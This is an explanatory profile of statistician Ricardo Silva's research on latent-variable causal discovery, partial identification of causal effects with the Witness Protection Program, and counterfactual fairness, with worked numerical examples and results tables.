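# Ricardo Silva: from causal discovery at Carnegie Mellon to statistics at UCL

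## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon: finding hidden causes in data, to 2005

Ricardo Silva is Professor of Statistical Machine Learning and Data Science at University College London (UCL). He works on causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what would happen if someone changed a quantity instead of only observing it. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2005. According to the ScholarLink profile *Dr. Ricardo Silva*, he then held a research fellowship at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London and spent a year at the Statistical Laboratory in Cambridge, both before UCL. He also worked at the Alan Turing Institute from 2017. That year, he and three co-authors introduced counterfactual fairness, a criterion for judging whether a prediction treats people fairly with respect to attributes such as race or sex.

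Silva's first degree was in computer science, with research in artificial intelligence, at the Universidade Federal do Ceará in Brazil, according to the scholarship programme Siebel Scholars. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Silva's 2005 thesis as "Automatic Discovery of Latent Variable Models", with Richard Scheines as adviser. Silva wrote the main papers from this period with Scheines, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes, who all held posts in both Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department and its centre for machine learning. The fullest of these papers appeared after Silva had moved to the Gatsby Unit. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) presented an algorithm that finds unrecorded causes from their effects on recorded data.

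### Causal graphs and what independence tests miss

*Generalized Measurement Models* (Silva and Scheines, 2005) illustrates the problem of finding hidden causes with the example of stress. No instrument measures stress directly, but blood pressure, hours of sleep and cold, sweaty hands all reflect it. Stress is a latent variable in this example, meaning a quantity that influences the data but was not recorded. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from direct causes to their effects and no cycles. The graph for this example has an arrow from stress to each of the three symptoms.

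Suppose a researcher is studying whether short sleep causes high blood pressure. Stress is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (short sleep) and the outcome (high blood pressure), and it can make the two vary together even if neither affects the other. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as when a doctor makes a patient sleep longer. If stress alone explained the association, that intervention would not change the patient's blood pressure.

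Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if the first gives no further information about the second once the third is known. For example, sleep and blood pressure would be independent given stress if stress fully explained the association between them. To infer a causal graph from such independences, researchers usually assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel.

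Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had developed many of the methods for this backward reasoning. The PC algorithm of Spirtes and Glymour starts with a line between every pair of recorded variables, deletes a line whenever the two variables are independent given some of the others, and then works out the direction of some of the remaining lines. Usually several graphs imply the same independences, so the algorithm returns the whole set, called the Markov equivalence class. A later algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for latent confounders. But Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* that FCI describes causal relations only among the recorded variables and cannot recover those among the latent ones.

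The group also knew that if each latent variable has at least three recorded effects free of other connections, standard search can recover information about how the latent variables cause one another. But somebody had to supply those groups of effects, and Silva's thesis work aimed to fill that gap.

In applied fields the usual tool was factor analysis, which models each recorded variable as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise. Many sets of weights fit equally well, so analysts pick one by "rotating" the solution until it looks simple. Silva and colleagues objected that no one had proved, under any general assumptions, that this practice converges on the true causal structure. They also quoted a popular textbook's claim that with models of relations between hidden variables, "the limits of scientific usefulness have been reached if not exceeded", and set out to show that it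 was wrong.

### The tetrad constraint

Take four indicators of one latent variable L, each a linear function of L plus its own independent noise:

Xᵢ = λᵢL + εᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The number λᵢ is the indicator's loading. Because the noise terms are independent, two indicators vary together only because both depend on L. Their covariance is σᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ var(L). If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and var(L) = 1, the covariance of the first two indicators is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

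With such data, PC deletes no lines from the fully connected graph it starts with. If each indicator has variance 1, the correlation between the first two is also 0.72. Conditioning on the third lowers it to 0.57, and conditioning on the third and fourth together lowers it to 0.51. It never reaches zero, because no recorded variable captures L completely.

The covariances nevertheless obey a strict rule. Split the four indicators into two pairs and multiply the covariances of the pairs. Whichever way one splits them, the product is λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ var(L)², so

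σ₁₂σ₃₄ = σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃.

Each of these equalities is a tetrad constraint. Now let the first two indicators share a second cause, which adds 0.1 to their covariance and touches no other:

| Product | One shared cause | Second cause of X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| σ₁₂σ₃₄ | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.82 × 0.42 = 0.3444 |
| σ₁₃σ₂₄ | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 |
| σ₁₄σ₂₃ | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 |

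The two equalities that involve σ₁₂σ₃₄ fail, while σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃ still holds. This pattern indicates that the extra connection is between X₁ and X₂ or between X₃ and X₄, since σ₁₂σ₃₄ contains the covariances of both pairs.

In *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the constraint to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who argued in 1904 that one general factor lay behind school marks in Classics, French, English and Mathematics. In 1987, Glymour, Scheines and others used tetrads to revise models whose latent variables the researcher had already specified. Silva and colleagues instead needed to infer the graph from the constraints. They proved that, in a linear model with faithfulness, if four variables are all correlated and all three products are equal, then a single variable accounts for every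 association among the four. If no recorded variable does so, that variable is latent.

Four indicators that satisfy all three equalities need not all be effects of the same cause. Three indicators of stress and one of depression also satisfy them, regardless of how stress and depression are related.

### BuildPureClusters

The algorithm, BuildPureClusters, first identifies pairs of variables that cannot share a hidden parent. Its most intuitive rule for doing this uses six variables. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ reflect stress and Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ reflect depression, every loading is 0.8, and the two latent variables each have variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.5. Covariances are then 0.64 within a group and 0.32 across groups. All the tetrad constraints hold among X₁, X₂, X₃ and Y₁, and among X₁, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. If X₁ and Y₁ shared a hidden parent, that parent would have to account for the constraints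 in both sets of four, and cov(X₁, X₂) × cov(Y₁, Y₂) would then have to equal cov(X₁, Y₂) × cov(X₂, Y₁). The first product is 0.4096 and the second is 0.1024, so X₁ and Y₁ cannot share a hidden parent. Two other rules, also using six variables, cover arrangements that this one misses.

The algorithm then groups the recorded variables into clusters. It starts with a line between every pair and deletes the line if the two variables are uncorrelated, if they become uncorrelated given a third, or if one of the rules separates them. Each group whose members all remain linked to one another, and that can't be enlarged without losing this property, becomes a candidate cluster with one latent variable as its parent.

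The algorithm then removes impure indicators. A pure indicator has a single latent parent, and that parent accounts for all its association with the other variables in the model. The algorithm removes variables that belong to two clusters, one member of each pair that may have a direct connection, variables that break the tetrad constraints their cluster implies, and finally any cluster with fewer than three indicators left. In an example with twelve variables, Silva and colleagues obtained two overlapping clusters of seven. Removing the two variables that belonged to both clusters, and one more with a possible direct connection to another variable, left five variables under one latent variable and four under the other.

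This leaves a measurement model, the part of a causal graph that links latent variables to the recorded variables that reflect them. A second procedure, MIMBuild, holds this model fixed and searches for arrows among the latent variables. It can use the PC algorithm, with tests on the correlations among recorded variables in place of independence tests on the latent variables. For their experiments, the team instead used greedy equivalence search (GES), which adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

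The method assumes that the causal graph has no cycles and that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not influence. It also assumes that faithfulness holds, that no recorded variable causes a latent one, and that every variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. The user does not need to know how many latent variables there are. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, a 2003 conference paper by Silva, Scheines and colleagues, described an earlier version that also required every latent variable to have three pure indicators somewhere in the data, a condition nobody can generally check. The 2006 algorithm drops this requirement and may leave out a latent variable that lacks three such indicators.

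With unlimited data, each latent variable in the output is guaranteed to correspond to a different real one, and the output's claims about which latent variable separates which indicators are guaranteed to be true. Among any set of mutually correlated indicators, at most one arrow from a latent variable may be misleading. MIMBuild then returns the correct Markov equivalence class for the latent variables found. If a user stops the search for separations early, the output is less detailed but still correct. These guarantees do not bound the error in a sample of a given size, and someone who knows the subject has to name the latent variables.

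The team also had to adapt the idealised procedure in their proofs to work on real samples. A latent variable with ten pure indicators has 210 possible sets of six, and a statistical test on any of them could split the cluster by mistake. Their working program therefore began by separating whole groups of three, and purified clusters by dropping variables until the model fitted. The experiments evaluate this more robust program rather than the idealised procedure.

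### Simulations and a test-anxiety questionnaire

Silva and colleagues generated data from nine models, combining three causal structures among the latent variables with three measurement models of increasing impurity. They drew ten samples at each of three sizes: 200, 1,000 and 10,000. They compared their method with factor analysis and FindHidden, a method by Gal Elidan and others. FindHidden looks for densely connected patches in a graph and tries a latent variable as the common cause of each patch. The table gives average error rates for one structure with three latent variables, at samples of 1,000. The pure model has three indicators per latent variable, and the impure model has six, half of them impure.

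| Error | BuildPureClusters | Factor analysis | FindHidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure: latent variables missed | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Pure: latent variables invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pure: indicators tied to a wrong latent variable | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Impure: latent variables missed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Impure: latent variables invented | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Impure: indicators tied to a wrong latent variable | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

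On pure data, BuildPureClusters missed one latent variable in six, while factor analysis missed none. BuildPureClusters did better on impure data, where factor analysis produced almost one spurious latent variable for every real one, and more than one (1.13) at samples of 200.

The comparison with FindHidden was closer. In the hardest setting, with four latent variables and half the indicators impure, FindHidden's own search added 70% of the possible false arrows among latent variables even at 10,000 observations. When the team kept FindHidden's clusters but searched for the arrows with GES, the figure fell to 10%, against 15% for BuildPureClusters. After this change, Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the two except at samples of 200. They argued that FindHidden looked better there because it missed latent variables and so had fewer arrows to get wrong. That explanation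 seems incomplete, because in one such setting FindHidden with GES added 10% of the possible false arrows and BuildPureClusters 55%, although FindHidden missed only 10% of the latent variables and BuildPureClusters 2%. Some of this may be chance, since each setting had ten draws. The firmer advantage of BuildPureClusters is that Silva and colleagues could say which features of its output to trust, whereas FindHidden returns one model from a set of indistinguishable ones without describing the set.

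All these data came from linear models that met the assumptions. A harder test used a survey of test anxiety, in which 335 male grade 12 students in British Columbia had answered 20 items about their symptoms during exams. Earlier factor analyses had found two factors, "emotionality" (a racing heart, jitters) and "worry". BuildPureClusters kept twelve items and largely reproduced this division without being given it, but split worry into two latent variables that the team labelled "cares about achieving" and "self-defeating". A chi-square test of the resulting model's fit gave no reason to reject it (p = 0.47). The p-value fell to zero when the two worry variables were merged back into one, and also when the older two-factor model was forced to be pure.

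The result is encouraging but not decisive. The team relaxed its own rule by allowing a latent variable with fewer than three indicators, and noted that the variable might stand for more than one real variable. The labels were the team's interpretation. The team also used data from the same 335 students to choose the model and to test it, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

### Impure indicators and nonlinear effects

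The method dropped eight of the 20 anxiety items, and a critic could fairly say that requiring pure indicators and linear effects will exclude much of what real questionnaires contain. Silva addressed the need for pure indicators in *Measuring Latent Causal Structure*, a 2010 book chapter. Its opening example has two main latent variables with three indicators each, and an extra hidden cause affects one indicator from each group. The 2006 algorithm can keep only one of the two latent variables, because the extra hidden cause makes any model that contains both impure. The new procedure recovered both from 200 simulated observations and marked the impure pair with a two-headed arrow.

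It does so by checking which sets of indicators violate the tetrad constraints. In a model with two latent variables, suppose A, B and C are indicators of the first, D, E and F are indicators of the second, and C and D share an extra hidden cause. Without that extra cause, any three indicators of one latent variable and one of the other would satisfy all the constraints. With it, ABCE, ABCF, ADEF and BDEF still do, but ABCD and CDEF fail, and the only indicators those two sets share are C and D. Silva proved that this pattern, together with a failure in ABEF, implies at least two latent variables and a further hidden cause of C and D.

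On data from 75 countries, with eleven indicators of industrialisation and democracy, every arrow the procedure drew from a latent variable to an indicator matched the accepted model, but it missed several two-headed arrows. It did less well on a study of depression with 204 respondents. It could not find the latent variable for impulsiveness, whose indicators correlated too weakly with the rest, and it assigned one self-esteem item to the wrong parent. The chapter relaxes the demand for purity but does not remove it, because each latent variable still needs four recorded variables whose associations it fully explains.

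Linearity is the harder problem. If the first two of the four indicators above have an additional effect of 0.3 times the square of L, and L follows a normal distribution, their covariance rises from 0.72 to 0.90 and no other covariance changes. The first product becomes 0.378 while the other two stay at 0.3024, the same pattern a second shared cause would produce. Ying and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the classical test can wrongly reject a single common cause. Silva and Scheines had anticipated something similar in 2005. They proposed treating the nonlinear part as a second latent variable with linear effects of its own, although it may be impossible to intervene on one of the two without changing the other. They also pointed out that if effects can take any form and the graph any shape, some latent-variable model will fit any data, so some assumption is necessary.

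Later researchers have loosened the assumptions one at a time. Ying and colleagues replace covariances with estimated functions that allow for nonlinear effects. This gives a test for four variables but not a way to search over many. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, use the curvature of the data's log-density to derive a condition that reduces to the tetrad constraint when everything is linear and Gaussian. Their algorithm still looks for pure indicators. Wang (2020), in *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types*, examined a successor to BuildPureClusters that grows clusters from groups of three, and found that it often works on yes-or-no answers even when the tetrad constraint holds only approximately.

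Another weakness of the 2006 method is its long chain of statistical tests, in which an early mistake can cause later ones. Ng, Dong and colleagues, including Spirtes, score whole graphs instead in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2024). They report better accuracy than test-based methods under the same kind of structural assumptions.

Dai and colleagues, again including Spirtes, relax the purity assumption the most. Their 2026 algorithm allows any arrangement of latent and recorded variables, including feedback loops, and they know of no earlier method that works without structural assumptions. It requires linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, because it uses features of the distribution that covariances do not capture. In Gaussian data, covariances contain all the information about how variables relate, so researchers looking for latent causes must still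 assume something about how the indicators connect to them.

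## Postdoctoral posts and the first years at UCL, 2005 to 2016

After the doctorate, Silva moved to London to join the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research centre at UCL, and then went to Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory. UCL ELLIS (2023), the university's unit in a European machine-learning network, describes both posts as postdoctoral, but another profile calls the Gatsby post a senior research fellowship. Silva probably returned to UCL between July 2008, when slides for the talk *Factorial Mixture of Gaussians and the Marginal Independence Model* still gave the Cambridge address, and June 2009, when a paper gave UCL's Department of Statistical Science. A biography on the lecture site VideoLectures, beside talks posted in May 2011, lists Silva as a lecturer. Silva was a professor by January 2023, but none of these profiles dates a promotion between the two ranks.

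Silva's main collaborator in the early years was Zoubin Ghahramani, who had spent seven years at the Gatsby Unit and also held an appointment at Carnegie Mellon. Ghahramani moved to Cambridge's engineering department in January 2006, according to the university's *Dr Zoubin Ghahramani joins the Department*. The university's list of Ghahramani's *Former Students and Postdocs* includes Silva, and the bibliography ML Anthology has four joint papers from 2007 to 2009. ML Anthology also lists *Tomography of the London Underground* (2017), an applied project from the UCL years in which Silva, Nicolò Colombo and Soong Moon Kang modelled data on where journeys begin and end.

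### Mixed graphs with Zoubin Ghahramani

BuildPureClusters, the algorithm from Silva's doctoral work, represented each hidden cause as a node in the causal graph. But researchers often have no interest in a hidden cause itself and only need to allow for it. In *The Hidden Life of Latent Variables*, Silva and Ghahramani (2009) give the example of a study of two blood-pressure drugs in patients also having chemotherapy for liver cancer. The chemotherapy affects the liver, the drugs affect blood pressure, and an unrecorded physiological factor affects both the liver and blood pressure.

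The chemotherapy dose gives information about blood pressure only once a doctor knows the state of the liver. If the liver is in poor condition despite a low dose, the hidden factor is probably responsible, and that factor also affects blood pressure. An ordinary causal graph of the five recorded variables cannot express this, because it needs an extra arrow from chemotherapy to blood pressure, which implies that the two are related even when nobody has examined the liver. A mixed graph can express it with a two-headed arrow between liver condition and blood pressure, which means that they share a cause left out of the graph.

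In the Gaussian version of the model, each recorded variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus an error term. If the matrix B holds the effects and V holds the variances and covariances of the errors, the covariance matrix of the recorded variables is

Σ = (I − B)⁻¹ V (I − B)⁻ᵀ.

Two errors can have a non-zero covariance in V only if a two-headed arrow joins their variables.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and updates it with data. Choosing a prior for V is difficult because its covariances constrain one another. Suppose three errors each have variance 1, and two-headed arrows join the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The two covariances cannot both be 0.8, because the first and third errors would then each account for 64% of the variance of the second, and since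 they are unrelated, the total would exceed 100%. Scheines and others had handled this in 1999 by giving each covariance its own prior and discarding impossible matrices, which can be inefficient.

Silva and Ghahramani instead started from the inverse Wishart distribution, a common prior for covariance matrices, and restricted it to possible matrices with zeros in the places that the graph G requires:

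p(V | G) = |V|^(−(δ+2m)/2) exp(−½ tr(V⁻¹U)) / I_G(δ, U).

Here m is the number of variables, the analyst sets δ and U, and I_G is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. For a graph with only two-headed arrows and variables with mean zero, n observations change δ to δ + n and U to U + S, where S is the sum of the products of the observed values. The probability of the data D under the graph is then

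p(D | G) = (2π)^(−nm/2) I_G(δ + n, U + S) / I_G(δ, U).

An analyst can compare this number across graphs to see which arrows the data support. No formula exists for I_G, so Silva and Ghahramani estimated it by random sampling.

In his 2008 slides, Silva argued that one might prefer this to naming each latent variable because the analyst would otherwise have to decide how many latent variables there are and which recorded variables they affect, and would need priors over parameters that "you didn't even care in the first place". He also reported a test on yeast data with 1,484 cases and six variables. A model with two-headed arrows, built from mixtures of Gaussian distributions, had predictive log-likelihoods between −7.18 and −7.31, against −9.68 to −10.78 for a model with explicit latent variables (higher is better). But only the model with two-headed arrows had a prior, which may explain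 some of the gap.

In his doctoral work, Silva aimed to learn how hidden causes affect one another. A mixed graph gives no information about these effects, so he and Ghahramani still considered factor models appropriate when many recorded variables share one hidden cause.

### The witness rule and how it fails

Silva's next major collaboration was with the statistician Robin Evans, on the size of a single causal effect. Evans was a research fellow at Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory from 2011 to 2013, after Silva had left, and is now a professor at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Robin Evans*. Silva did much of the work while visiting Oxford's statistics department. They published a first version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014 and a much longer one, *Causal Inference through a Witness Protection Program*, two years later (Silva and Evans, 2016).

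They wanted to estimate the average causal effect (ACE) of a treatment X on an outcome Y when nobody had assigned the treatment at random. If both are yes-or-no variables, the effect is

ACE = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)),

where do(X = 1) stands for an intervention that gives everyone the treatment. The usual approach is to compare treated and untreated people who have the same values of some covariates Z, and then average the differences over the population. This gives the correct answer if Z removes all confounding, in which case Z is an admissible set. Analysts often adjust for every covariate they have, but that can create bias. If one hidden cause affects the treatment, another affects the outcome, and both affect a covariate, then adjusting for that covariate makes the two hidden causes dependent.

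In 2013 Entner, Hoyer and Spirtes published a rule for finding an admissible set without knowing the causal graph. It considers covariates that neither X nor Y affects. Suppose that one of them, W, and a set of others, Z, meet two conditions:

- W and Y are dependent given Z.
- W and Y are independent given Z and X.

Then Z is admissible, and Silva and Evans call W its witness. The two conditions suggest that W is related to Y only through X. If X and Y still had a hidden common cause, knowing X would make W informative about that cause, so W would remain associated with Y. In the same way, knowing the state of the liver made the chemotherapy dose informative about the hidden factor.

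The argument relies on faithfulness, since an independence could also arise from effects that cancel. Suppose that researchers send a letter to a random half of a group of patients, encouraging them to take a drug. Half of all patients have an unrecorded trait that affects both their behaviour and their response:

| | Without the trait | With the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug, no letter | 10% | 30% |
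| Take the drug, letter | 20% | 60% |
| Risk of hospital admission without the drug | 30% | 30% |
| Risk of hospital admission with the drug | 50% | 10% |

The average risk would be 30% whether everyone or nobody took the drug, so the average effect is zero. But among those who choose to take it, three quarters have the trait and the admission rate is 20%, with or without the letter. Among those who do not take it, the rate is 30%, again with or without the letter. The letter is therefore independent of admission given drug use. It is still associated with admission overall (26% with the letter, 28% without), because it changes how many people take the drug. Both conditions hold with no covariates in Z, and the rule gives an effect of 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10.

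Exact cancellation may be rare, but near-cancellation causes the same error. If 58% rather than 60% of patients with both the trait and the letter took the drug, faithfulness would hold, but the admission rates among drug takers would be 20.3% with the letter and 20.0% without it. A study would need millions of patients to detect that difference reliably. Silva and Evans point out that such cases can occur at any finite sample size.

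### From a single estimate to bounds

The letter in this example is an instrumental variable because it affects the treatment, shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Even knowing this, a researcher cannot calculate the treatment's effect exactly. For yes-or-no variables, Balke and Pearl had worked out the narrowest range the data allow, which here is −0.36 to 0.44. Finding a range when the data and assumptions do not fix a single value is called partial identification. Silva and Evans proved that if an instrument and the outcome are independent given the treatment, the width of this range is 1 minus the absolute difference the instrument makes to the probability of treatment. In the example, the width is 1 − (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.8.

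Their method, the Witness Protection Program, is a compromise between the single estimate and this wide range. It uses the witness rule to find W and Z, and then treats W as an approximate instrument. It allows the dependencies that the rule would forbid but limits their strength. The limits are tolerances that the analyst sets, with U standing for the hidden common causes of X and Y:

| Tolerance | What it limits |
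|---|---|
| ε_w | The change in the probability of the outcome when the witness changes but treatment and U do not |
| ε_y | The difference that U makes to the probability of the outcome, given treatment and witness |
| ε_x | The difference that U makes to the probability of treatment, given the witness |
| β (lower and upper) | The ratio of the probability of U given the witness to its overall probability |

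If every ε is 0 and both values of β are 1, the range shrinks to the witness rule's estimate. Looser tolerances always give a range that includes that estimate.

The drug example shows how one tolerance, ε_y, works. Among patients who received no letter, 20% took the drug, and 20% of those who took it were admitted. We don't know what the admission rate would have been for the other 80% had they taken it, but the tolerance puts it within ε_y of 20%. The same reasoning limits the rate if nobody had taken the drug. Together, the limits put the average effect within ε_y of −0.10, and the patients who received the letter give the same answer. A tolerance of 0.05 gives a range from −0.15 to −0.05. This range misses the true value of zero because drug takers who lack the trait have a risk 0.30 above the average for drug takers, which is more than the tolerance allows.

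To combine all the tolerances, Silva and Evans extended a procedure by Dawid and Ramsahai. The unknowns are the four probabilities of the outcome under an intervention, one for each combination of treatment and witness. The calculation has four steps:

1. For any single value of U, the tolerances confine these probabilities, and the probability of treatment, to a region with a finite number of corners. The procedure lists the corners.
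2. It uses them to calculate the corresponding joint probabilities of treatment and outcome.
3. The population mixes people with different values of U in unknown proportions, so its probabilities must lie inside the shape that the corners span. The sides of this shape are linear inequalities that connect the unknowns to the observed frequencies.
4. Linear programming, a standard way to maximise or minimise a quantity under linear inequalities, finds the largest and smallest average effects that satisfy them.

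The method does this for each combination of values of Z and averages the results, weighting each by how common its combination is. Because a sample gives only estimates of the frequencies, the method repeats the calculation for many plausible sets of frequencies. It drops a witness if more than 95% of these sets contradict the tolerances. Silva and Evans also derived approximate formulas that ran about 200 times faster in one test but widened the ranges by 0.15 on average.

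One could avoid bounds by putting a prior on the hidden causes. Silva and Evans tried this on a million simulated observations with a true effect of −0.20 and an instrumental-variable range of −0.50 to 0.38. Three different priors gave average estimates of −0.29, −0.05 and −0.07. More data would not have resolved the disagreement, because the data could not distinguish between effects within the range.

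### Simulations and a flu vaccine study

For the main simulations, Silva and Evans generated problems with eight covariates in which adjusting for all of them was always wrong. Some problems had a valid witness and others had none. In the "hard" problems, adjusting for everything gave an error of at least 0.1. Each of the four settings had 100 data sets of 5,000 observations. The table shows average errors with every ε set to 0.20. When a method gives a range, the error is the distance from the true effect to the nearest point in the range. For the two kinds of bounds, the median width is in brackets.

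| Setting | Adjust for all | No adjustment | Witness rule | Bounds, β = 1 | Bounds, β from 0.9 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, valid witness | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 (0.24) | 0.00 (0.53) |
| Easy, valid witness | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 (0.24) | 0.00 (0.54) |
| Hard, no valid witness | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.07 (0.24) | 0.01 (0.51) |
| Easy, no valid witness | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.52) |

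The witness rule did worst where no valid witness existed. In theory it should have found none, but it nearly always found one because Silva and Evans used a looser test of independence than Entner and colleagues had. The bounds reduced the error, although any range would do so to some extent. In the hard setting without a valid witness, adding 0.12 on either side of the witness rule's estimate would also have cut the average error from 0.19 to roughly 0.07. The simulations therefore do not show that the method places its ranges better than a plain margin of error would. The method's advantage is that an analyst can see which assumptions produce a range of a given width.

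Silva and Evans also applied the method to records of 2,681 patients from a flu vaccination study. Its researchers had randomly chosen which doctors received a letter reminding them to vaccinate patients. The outcome was later admission to hospital with chest problems, so a negative effect would favour the vaccine. With the letter as an instrument, the effect could lie anywhere from −0.23 to 0.64.

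The letter did not qualify as a witness under the new method, which instead selected a history of diabetes, with age group and sex as the admissible set. With every ε at 0.2 and β between 0.9 and 1.1, the range was −0.10 to 0.17, much narrower than the instrumental-variable range but still not enough to show whether the vaccine helped. A history of kidney complications, with a different admissible set, gave a similar range of −0.08 to 0.16, though that model fitted the data less well.

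### Choosing the tolerances

The width of the range depends heavily on tolerances that the data cannot determine. An analyst can choose the widest range that would still be useful and work out which tolerances produce it, but very different assumptions can give the same width. In the simulations, the ranges were about 0.30 wide both with every ε at 0.25 and β at 1, and with every ε at 0.05 and β at 0.9.

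Silva and Evans also proposed a way to choose tolerances automatically. The witness rule often finds several admissible sets, and if faithfulness holds, they should all give the same effect. The method therefore picks the smallest tolerances whose range covers all the estimates. In the flu data it found 48 pairs of witnesses and admissible sets. The estimates from these pairs agreed closely, which led to ranges of −0.01 to 0.01 and −0.02 to 0.02. Silva and Evans concluded that the effect was probably no larger than 0.02 in either direction.

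That conclusion needs much stronger assumptions than the earlier range. It assumes that the witness changes the probability of admission by at most one percentage point when treatment and hidden causes stay the same. Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence if the same hidden cause biases all of them. In the hard simulations without a valid witness, the narrowest automatic ranges had an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.004 when a valid witness existed. The result also depended on the method for choosing tolerances. In a 2014 preprint of the paper, Silva and Evans used a different automatic method on the flu data and obtained a range of 0.01 to 0.02. This would suggest slight harm from the vaccine, but they noted that the uncertainty in the lower bound included zero.

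Silva has acknowledged this limitation. The abstract of his 2018 seminar begins, "Causal inference from observational data requires untestable assumptions" (UCL ELLIS, 2018). He then argued that, because assumptions may fail, researchers need to understand how their conclusions change under different ones.

A study of married women's wages in 1976 shows how this can help. Silva and Evans used a version of the method for linear models to estimate the effect of work experience on wages from 753 records. The estimated ranges fell into two clusters, and small violations of faithfulness could not explain the gap. The ranges closer to zero all came from adjusting for the hours a woman had worked in 1975, which were already part of the measure of her experience. Silva and Evans removed that covariate and repeated the analysis.

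## The Alan Turing Institute and counterfactual fairness, from 2017

In 2017 Silva listed two affiliations on his papers, UCL and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. A 2023 biography gives his title at the institute as Faculty Fellow. It is unclear exactly when the fellowship began or whether it continues. Silva still listed the institute on papers in 2019, but only UCL on papers from January 2023 and February 2024.

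The institute linked Silva with three researchers from other universities. Matt Kusner worked at the institute and Warwick, and Chris Russell at the institute and Surrey. Joshua Loftus, listed under New York University, was a research fellow at the institute during the work. Their paper *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) lists Kusner, Loftus and Russell as equal contributors. The four wrote another paper that year, a review of the field in 2018 and a paper on decisions in 2019.

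### What the definition requires

An insurer can treat drivers of different races unfairly even if it leaves race out of its calculations. Kusner and colleagues used an invented example to explain why. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, members of that race pay more for no good reason.

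Race is a protected attribute here, a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Another common criterion, demographic parity, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, but it allows unfairness within a group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits equal proportions of men and women but picks only the women who faced the fewest barriers.

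Kusner and colleagues instead compared each person with a counterfactual version of the same person. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual had some other variable been different. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it would have had the same distribution had the person's protected attribute been different:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

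for every prediction y and every possible value a′ of the attribute. Here A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded features, and U is the set of latent variables, or background factors, that influence those features. Both sides concern a person with X = x and A = a. The left side keeps the actual attribute, and the right side changes it to a′.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps:

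1. Infer the person's background factors U from X and A.
2. Change A to a′ in the equations of the causal model, leaving U as it was.
3. Recompute everything that A affects, including the prediction.

Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is X = 2A + U, where A is the protected attribute and U is aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and X = 5 must have U = 3. If A were 0, a prediction equal to X would fall from 5 to 3, while a prediction equal to U would stay at 3. The insurer cannot measure U, but it can calculate U as X − 2A. The fair prediction therefore uses A to remove A's influence from X.

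Any prediction based only on variables that the attribute does not affect is counterfactually fair. An analyst would normally look for the most accurate prediction that meets this criterion. Kusner and colleagues also outlined a path-specific version, in which only some effects of the attribute count as unfair. For example, if women freely choose to apply to more competitive university courses, an analyst might accept the resulting difference in admission rates.

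### The law-school experiment

The main test used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and scores on the entrance exam (the LSAT), with race and sex as protected attributes. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both earlier grades and exam scores, so a fair prediction could not use those grades and scores directly.

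They built two fair predictors. For Fair K, they assumed that a latent variable, knowledge, affects grades and exam scores alongside race and sex, and they based the predictions on each student's estimated knowledge. For Fair Add, they subtracted the part of each student's grades and scores that race and sex predict, and used the remainder. They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better).

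| Predictor | Information used | Error | Increase over Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam scores, race and sex | 0.873 | – |
| Unaware | Grades and exam scores | 0.894 | 2.4% |
| Fair Add | Remainders after removing race and sex | 0.918 | 5.2% |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 6.4% |

It is hard to tell how much predictive power the fair models kept, even though the loss of accuracy looks small, because the comparison did not include predicting the same grade for everyone.

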